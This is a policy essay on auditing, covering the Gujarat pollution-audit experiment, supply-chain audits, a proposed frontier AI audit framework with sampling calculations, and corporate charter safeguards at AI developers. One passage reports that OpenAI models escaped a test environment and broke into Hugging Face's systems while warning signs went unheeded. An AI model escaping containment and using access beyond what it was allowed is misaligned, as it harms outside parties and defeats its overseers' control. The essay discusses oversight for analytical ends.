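Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each plant hired a certified private auditor, who had to visit in three different seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator.

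The safeguards looked strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify the firm for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, with laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but lost.

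### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
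2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

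To score accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with its re-check:

error = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of re-check readings

The researchers averaged the errors for water and for air, then took the mean of the two. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the re-checks on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. Studies of auditing rarely have such an independent measure of what the auditor should have found.

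### Effects on false reports and pollution

Under the old rules, 93 percent of the auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) were within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the readings in the re-checks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose that range, because it shows compliance without attracting attention.

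| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of legal readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new rules therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

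Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest audits seem to have changed conduct mostly where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit.

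The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the reduction, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings. The experiment also tested the four changes together, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Plants might have learned to corrupt the re-checkers if the scheme had lasted longer than two years. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

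### Factory audits and the Ali Enterprises fire

Clothing brands and other international buyers also rely on private auditors, who check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company conducted at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 percent fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before. Teams with more training in audit skills reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than mixed or all-female ones.

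The 8 percent effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, but Short and colleagues had no re-checks. They could count the violations auditors reported but not the ones auditors missed, so if auditors overlooked half of all violations no matter who paid, the researchers could not have detected it. Who paid was not random either, although the researchers compared each supplier with itself over time. Auditors have also told Human Rights Watch that they were asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or by separate email to keep them out of the report.

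*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the supply-chain research, concluded that audited companies should not pay their auditors and that auditors should rotate. The first change looks more important. Gujarat already limited repeat audits to three years and still got false reports, because a new auditor who wants the next contract has the same reason to be lenient as the old one.

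The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi shows how dangerous a bad audit can be. On 20 August 2012 it was certified under SA8000, a standard that includes workplace safety. On 11 September it caught fire, and more than 250 people died. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, the building had no fire alarms and both second-floor exits were permanently locked. The Italian company RINA had certified the factory without visiting it, after subcontracting the inspection to a firm that the scheme's accreditation body had not accredited. Survivors recalled having to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs.

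Earlier audits had not prevented this either. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main known buyer, said in a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* page that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, the last in December 2011, until no fire safety findings were left. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith. If that is true, the audits did more harm than no audit would have, because they reassured a buyer that might otherwise have asked questions.

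RINA stood by its report and blamed the government for failing to follow up its inspections. When labour groups asked for the audit reports, the bodies behind the standard cited confidentiality. Survivors and campaigners complained in 2018 to the Italian office that handles disputes under the OECD guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the complainants, says in *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* that RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families. The case closed in December 2020, more than eight years after the fire.

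### The proposal to audit AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers face the kind of scrutiny that is routine in finance and aviation. The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. In an audit, a third party would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, although this work also gives them first-hand knowledge of what goes wrong.

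Audits differ greatly in how much they can prove, so the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main access | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, limited internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
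| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs, safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, wider interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of all models, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

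At the first two levels, the auditor has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

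Existing assessments fell well short of this. Most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. Their contracts were usually confidential, and the developer could refuse them access to its next model. Evaluators mostly tested models for dangerous abilities and paid little attention to how the company made decisions or policed its platform. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of assessment, including those at government institutes.

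The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. METR has also read an unredacted safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. An auditor could similarly read OpenAI's entire Pentagon contract and report whether the published clauses represent it fairly.

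### Do use restrictions fall within its scope?

The proposal is mainly about safety and security. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Misuse is the category closest to use restrictions, but the paper defines it as harmful activity by "malicious actors", and its examples include cyberattacks, fraud and weapons of mass destruction. Surveillance isn't among the examples, though the list is open-ended. A police force or defence ministry with a signed contract doesn't fit the description of a malicious actor well.

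Auditors would, however, test a company against its own safety and security policies, and a developer could choose to include its usage policy among them. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier version elsewhere. Their examples are versions built for a government agency and models running in a customer's own data centre. Claude Gov is this kind of product. The methods would therefore suit use restrictions, but whoever commissions the audit would have to include those restrictions explicitly in its scope.

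The developer would also have to make a claim that an auditor can test. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders have done so little verification partly because companies' claims have been too vague. For example, "We do not permit mass surveillance" only states a policy, which an auditor could confirm by reading the company's website. A testable claim would be "No customer had an exception to this rule between January and June, and our classifier ran on every government deployment."

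### A worked audit of a surveillance red line

If a developer makes that second claim and adds that it knows of no breaches, the auditor should start with the contracts and the list of exceptions, because a single exception would disprove the claim without anyone reading a prompt. The auditor should then look for breaches in actual use.

Assume, with invented figures, that customers held 10 million sessions in six months and that 1 in 100,000 broke the rule, making 100 breaches. If the auditor reads *n* sessions chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

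P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of sessions that break the rule, or 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 finds a breach only about 1 percent of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the sample needed for any chosen chance of success:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs to read about 300,000 sessions. At 15 minutes each, that would take 75,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people. A smaller sample with no breaches would be poor evidence of compliance. Even if 30,000 of the 10 million sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time.

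A classifier can narrow the search. Suppose it catches a share *d* of the breaches, here 90 percent, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other sessions, here 0.1 percent. The share of flagged sessions that are real breaches is:

q = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The classifier flags 90 breaches and about 10,000 innocent sessions, so *q* is about 0.9 percent. Using *q* in place of *p* in the sample formula gives about 334 sessions, which one person could read in just over two weeks.

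This works only if the classifier is as good as the developer believes. The auditor could check this with test accounts like those suggested earlier for misuse reports. If the classifier caught 90 of 100 invented breaches, its true detection rate for breaches of that kind would probably be between 83 and 94 percent. In this example the classifier misses 10 real breaches among nearly 10 million unflagged sessions, so the auditor would need to read about 2.6 million of those sessions, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

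Human reviewers miss breaches too, because a prompt rarely shows whether anyone consented. If they recognised only half of the breaches they read, they would need about 670 flagged sessions.

### When logs are missing, incomplete or classified

Now suppose the developer has logs for only 95 percent of the sessions, and 80 of the 100 breaches took place in the other 5 percent. The auditor would need to read about 1,600 flagged sessions to have the same chance of finding a breach. Even reading every flagged session would reveal only 18 of the 100 breaches, and reading more of the logs would not uncover the 80 that left no record. The auditor could therefore honestly give an opinion only on the logged sessions.

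Short retention periods cause a similar problem. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days and the auditor comes once a year, the auditor can see about 8 percent of the year. A customer who knows the date of the visit can follow the restrictions for only the month before it. If customers hold the logs, the auditor also has to trust that they haven't removed anything.

The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on re-checking. A second inspector there could return to the plant ten days later and measure the pollution again. An AI auditor can't re-examine deleted prompts, so re-checking an AI audit requires a copy of the logs that neither the developer nor the customer can alter. Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logs in level 4, a level they considered infeasible in January 2026. A developer could start more simply, for example by depositing sealed copies of a random sample of its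 logs with an outside body every day.

Classified systems are even harder to audit, because the developer may be unable to read the prompts itself, as with Claude Gov, and the auditor would then depend on the Pentagon for access. In Gujarat, the audits went to a regulator that had no stake in the plants and could close them down. An audit of a developer's limits on military use would examine the government's own conduct as a customer, so the findings should go to an overseer such as the inspector general, not to the office that bought the model.

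Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is sensible for commercial records, but a developer that cannot legally open a classified system has a good reason, so the auditor shouldn't treat its refusal as a sign of guilt. The auditor should still report that the red line is unverified for that system.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

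Privacy is the most serious objection to reading customers' sessions. In the worked example, about 331 of the 334 flagged sessions would be innocent, and some would contain medical or legal problems that people had told nobody else about. Reading 334 sessions is far less intrusive than reading 300,000, and the auditor could read them with names removed, on a machine that prevents copying. OpenMined, which develops software for private data analysis, has tested a secure system for such evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

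But the classifier still has to scan everyone's sessions, and the developer has to keep them long enough for the audit, so a government with a warrant could obtain them. Removing names can also hide evidence, since an auditor may need to know who someone is to judge whether they consented to tracking. These are good reasons to let hospitals and law firms keep their sessions out of the sample. They are weaker reasons to exempt a police force or intelligence agency whose use the restriction was written to control, provided the auditor protects the people in its files.

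Trade secrets are a weaker objection to auditing use restrictions than to auditing for dangerous abilities. An auditor checking for dangerous abilities may need a model's weights or training data, which are among a developer's most valuable assets, while one checking a use restriction mostly needs contracts, exceptions, logs and the classifier's settings. Companies already show comparable material to financial auditors and potential buyers under confidentiality agreements. An attacker could use the classifier's settings to avoid detection, but the auditor can examine them at the developer's offices and publish only the result.

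The cost of an audit is small for a large developer. A $1 million audit would be 0.5 percent of a $200 million Pentagon contract. A start-up might not be able to afford it, so requiring the same audit of every developer might strengthen the biggest companies. A rule could avoid this by applying only to developers whose sales to police, intelligence or military customers exceed a certain value.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

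An audit can meet all these objections and still be worthless if the auditor fears losing the client. Microsoft chose the firms that reviewed its Israeli contracts, and Global Network Initiative members choose their assessors from an accredited list. Brundage and colleagues point out that Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting there before Enron collapsed. They want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the developer, firms to separate auditing from consulting, and people to wait before moving between auditors and developers.

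These rules would help, but they leave the main problem in place. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay only from level 3 upwards. At levels 1 and 2, which they recommend for now, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. They call for urgent research into alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry, and hope for progress by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a specific option.

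For audits of restrictions on surveillance, a levy or a regulator's fund looks better than insurance. Insurers want accurate audits when they expect to pay for the harm, but people who never learn that someone used a model to track them won't make a claim, so an insurer could lose very little by overlooking the breach.

The rest of the Gujarat reform would be possible but awkward to copy. Random assignment requires several competent auditors, and AI has few. Auditors in other industries often try to earn no more than 10 or 15 percent of their income from one client, which would be hard with so few frontier developers to audit. Re-checks look more practical. A second team could reread a random fifth of the sessions the first team had cleared, or slip known breaches into the sample and see whether the first team reported them. Either method would expose lazy auditors as well as those biased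 toward the developer.

### What the law requires

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside assessment of frontier AI was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but disclosed less, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent.

The European Union had come closest to requiring audits. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations, unless they can't find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The code's external evaluations cover a model's risks and need not examine whether a particular customer obeyed a ban on surveillance. Brundage and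 colleagues judged that the California and New York laws on frontier AI only partly covered misuse.

A legal duty would cover companies that would never volunteer, but its details would matter more than its existence. Gujarat's plants had already spent 13 years under a court order to hire auditors when the experiment began. A useful law on AI use restrictions would have to specify who appoints the auditor, which logs the developer must keep, and who can impose a penalty when the auditor finds a breach.

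## Charter provisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer can bind itself without waiting for a law by writing a use restriction into its charter, the legal document that creates a corporation and that its directors must obey. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so anyone can get copies from the state of their charters, which Delaware calls certificates of incorporation. Both companies have used charter provisions and related agreements to protect their missions from investors, but neither is known to have used one to rule out a particular use of its models.

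### What a charter can bind

A charter governs the corporation, its directors and its stockholders. It doesn't bind customers, so a developer would have to repeat the restriction in each contract. Changing a Delaware charter normally requires approval by the board and a majority of the voting stock, followed by a public filing. The charter can require a larger majority, or the consent of a separate class of stock. A company can therefore make a clause very hard to remove by issuing a special share to an outside body and requiring that body's vote for any change to the clause.

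If a company exceeds the powers in its charter, Delaware's general corporation law lets a stockholder ask a court to stop it, and the state's attorney general can sue too. But the forbidden act usually remains valid. A court can set aside a contract only if the customer is also a party to the case and the judge thinks setting it aside is fair. If the customer is the federal government, it is generally immune from suit in state courts.

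Both businesses are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. A decision satisfies this duty if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could therefore probably either accept or refuse a surveillance contract without breaking the law.

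The people a company affects can't enforce this duty, because the public benefit creates no duty to them on the directors' part. The woman whose phone records the detective uploaded could not sue even if Anthropic's directors had ignored her interests. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares or, if the shares trade on a national stock exchange, at least $2 million worth.

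Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the company, values the OpenAI nonprofit's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. At that valuation, the two percent minimum is a stake of about $10 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, the minimum will fall to $2 million.

Even a stockholder who wins may not get much. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith unless the charter says it does, so a company can protect its directors from paying damages for it. The 2 percent minimum holding applies only to claims about the balance. A stockholder who alleged that the company had broken an explicit ban in its charter probably wouldn't have to meet it, which is one advantage of a specific clause over a general mission.

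Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone certify it, although its charter can require both. The law gives the status itself little protection. When the Delaware General Assembly first created public benefit corporations, an ordinary corporation needed the approval of 90 percent of each class of stock to become one. The current chapter sets no special majority for becoming a public benefit corporation or for giving up the status.

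### OpenAI's 2018 Charter

OpenAI also published a statement of principles in 2018, which it calls its Charter. This is separate from its certificate of incorporation. It covers broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", which could plausibly cover mass surveillance. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead.

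*Not For Private Gain* pointed out that the promise to stop and assist would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally, and it isn't there. The same reasoning applies to the passage on concentrating power. OpenAI did agree with the attorneys general to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this a key concession. An attorney general could therefore object if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would be much harder to prove that a particular government contract "unduly" concentrates power.

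### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business and do charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed for changes. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation.

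The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware secured most of the same conditions in a separate statement.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits | No definition of "safety and security issues" |
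| Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it | The documents that give its detailed powers are not public |
| Choice of directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Most directors sit on both boards; a two-thirds stockholder vote can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in 12 months |
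| Notice | The California attorney general gets 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of state | A right to notice is not a veto |
| Meetings | Members of a nonprofit board committee are available twice a year, and senior company staff quarterly | The public learns nothing about what they discuss |
| Reporting | A public report on progress toward the mission at least once a year | No required figures |

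The rule in the first row goes further than ordinary public benefit law, under which directors balance the mission against profit. On safety and security, the directors may not consider profit. OpenAI put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit must approve any change to the part of the certificate that states the mission, and any change that would particularly harm its special class of shares.

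If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement lists no fines or other penalties, so a judge would decide the remedy. The agreement ends only if both sides consent, and California's attorney general kept all existing powers over charities. The next section covers California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". A person under surveillance still couldn't sue, but an attorney general could sue on everyone's behalf without owning shares.

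Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's published list of commitments mentions surveillance, weapons or government customers. The closest provision in the California agreement is a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers "and others". Whether the agreements matter for use restrictions therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", which includes putting a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. If the term is read broadly, OpenAI's directors had to ignore the revenue when they considered the Pentagon agreement. A narrow reading would limit the rule to matters such as a model's ability to help build biological weapons, making the Pentagon agreement an ordinary business decision.

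Even the broad reading wouldn't ban anything. Directors could sincerely believe that helping a democratic country's military serves humanity, and a court would be reluctant to tell them they were wrong.

### The first year of the agreements

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of the commitments in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, usually because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Its writers work for two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, so another reviewer might have rated OpenAI more favorably. But any outsider would find it hard to replace the eight presumptions with firmer findings, because the evidence is private.

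The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. Outsiders don't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The main evidence on the other side is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server in early July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing within days. Not For Private Gain argued that this casts doubt on whether OpenAI puts safety first in practice. Nobody outside OpenAI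 knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

The assessment also asked whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract. OpenAI could answer yes or no without revealing anything secret, and the answer would show whether the company treats military use as a safety matter.

OpenAI maintains that its structure works as intended. It wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation "controls the for-profit business", which shares its mission. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the investigation. In court, however, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

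OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding conditions, which was to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* noted that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee he joined publishes very little that anyone could use to do so.

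### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". No attorney general has required Anthropic to put this purpose ahead of profit in safety decisions. The company relies instead on who chooses its directors.

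Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a group of five people with no financial stake in the company who would eventually choose most of its board. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, and elects four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. They know a lot about security and public institutions, but none represents people a government might use Claude to watch.

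The seven founders will control most other votes. When Anthropic lists its shares, a company they own will receive a Class F share carrying 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three remaining directors. Public stockholders therefore can't outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

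The trust's majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch, says that one of the trust's four seats is a "designated" one. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. Without the designated director, the trust and the founders would have chosen three directors each. Mowshowitz (2026) appears to be referring to this arrangement when he concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

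Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described several ways to do this, including an agreement between the trustees and the stockholders. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Defenders of this arrangement called it a failsafe in case the trustees misused their power. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

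The certificate in force before the share sale offers some reassurance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the certificate, found nothing in it that lets stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

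Suppose the 2023 route survives the listing, the required majority is 75 percent, and the founders' share counts toward it. All three assumptions are uncertain. The founders would have 50.1 percent of the votes and would need another 24.9 percent, or about half of the public's votes, to amend the trust. Public investors could not amend it without the founders, but this would not protect the trust if a moderately sympathetic group of investors sided with the founders.

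Like OpenAI's agreements, Anthropic's stated benefit and the provisions giving the trust power over the board don't mention surveillance or weapons. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that requirement depends on the model's abilities, not on how a customer uses it. If Anthropic's chief executive had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, nothing in the stated benefit would clearly have stopped him. The trustees could have replaced directors afterwards, or they could equally have decided that the contract was good for humanity.

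### How Ben & Jerry's protected mission fared

Neither structure has yet gone through an open conflict between the people responsible for protecting the mission and the owners of the business, but a similar arrangement at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement provided for an independent board. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the board's members, and the independent directors chose their own successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the brand's social mission and essential integrity, while Unilever had primary responsibility for financial and operational matters. The agreement was a contract rather than a charter clause, but it was meant to serve the same purpose.

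The arrangement worked reasonably well for about two decades, and Ben & Jerry's campaigned on causes that most subsidiaries of large companies would avoid. In July 2021 it announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, saying sales there were inconsistent with its values. Several US states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever under laws against boycotts of Israel. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued to keep his business.

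In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Zinger, who could keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever considered the sale an operational decision, which the agreement left to Unilever, while the independent board considered it a decision about the social mission. Both descriptions were accurate, and the agreement had no rule for which took precedence.

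Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in federal court in New York that July and asked for an order blocking the arrangement while the case continued. Judge Andrew Carter refused in August. Ben & Jerry's had to show that it would suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair, and Carter found the predicted damage to its brand too speculative. He was assessing harm to Ben & Jerry's, not the effect of the sales on Palestinians, which was the reason for the original decision.

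The two sides settled in December 2022 without disclosing the terms, and Zinger kept the business. Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had agreed in the settlement to respect the board's authority over the social mission and to pay $5 million for human rights groups of the brand's choice. Ben & Jerry's also alleged that Unilever had then blocked public statements supporting Palestinian refugees and threatened to dismantle the board. In a later filing, it alleged that Unilever had removed its chief executive over the brand's activism. Unilever denied breaking the agreement.

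Unilever split off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. That month Magnum introduced new rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on service, and said that the board's long-serving chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had led it through both lawsuits, was no longer eligible. Magnum presented the rules as good governance, and term limits are common on corporate boards, but an owner that can decide who qualifies as an independent director has a good deal of control over what those directors do.

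The agreement let the board take a much larger owner to court and get a legal settlement, and the public learned about a conflict that Unilever could otherwise have handled in private. But the board failed to end the specific use it opposed, the sale of the ice cream in Israeli settlements.

An AI developer could have the same argument over a military contract. OpenAI's safety committee might call the contract a safety matter while managers called it a commercial one, and the published agreement doesn't specify who would decide. Managers would also have a timing advantage. Unilever announced the sale to Zinger before the board could get to court, and a developer could deliver a model to a classified network just as quickly.

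### A sample clause on one use

A charter clause could avoid some of these problems by naming a single use and leaving less to argue about. A simplified version might read:

> (1) The corporation shall not supply an AI model to a government body, or to anyone acting for one, for bulk surveillance, and shall end any such use within seven days of learning of it. (2) "Bulk surveillance" means using a model to analyse the communications, movements or biometric data of more than 1,000 people without their consent, in order to single out individuals. This definition applies whether or not the law permits the analysis, however the customer obtained the data, and even if the customer divides the work into smaller batches. (3) The corporation shall not supply a model to a government body unless the contract repeats this ban and gives the auditor in clause 5 enough access to check it. (4) The Guardian,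 a nonprofit independent of the corporation and its customers, shall hold the only Class G share. No amendment, waiver, merger or transfer of a model may weaken this article without the Guardian's written consent. The corporation shall publish any proposed change 90 days before the Guardian decides. (5) Each year the corporation shall publish a certificate, signed by its chief executive and by an auditor whom the Guardian selects. The certificate shall state whether any customer had an exception, whether anyone confirmed a breach, and what proportion of government use the auditor could check. (6) The Guardian may sue to enforce this article, and the corporation shall pay its reasonable costs.

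The Guardian gets a share because Delaware law gives stockholders a vote on charter amendments and the right to sue. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust hold special shares for similar reasons. After its listing, Anthropic could probably adopt such a clause with only the votes of its board and founders. Without the Guardian's share, the same people could remove the clause a year later.

**Does it bind the company and this customer?** The sample clause binds the company directly and the customer through the contract that paragraph 3 requires. In the earlier example, an Army command wanted to search purchased location data on two million phones for foreign agents. OpenAI's amended agreement leaves room to argue about whether one search is surveillance and whether the Army meant to include Americans. The sample clause forbids the search because the search covers far more than 1,000 people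 and is meant to single some of them out. The clause wouldn't stop a detective from tracking one woman, which the usage policy would still govern. A developer with this clause would also have to give up Pentagon work on "any lawful use" terms.

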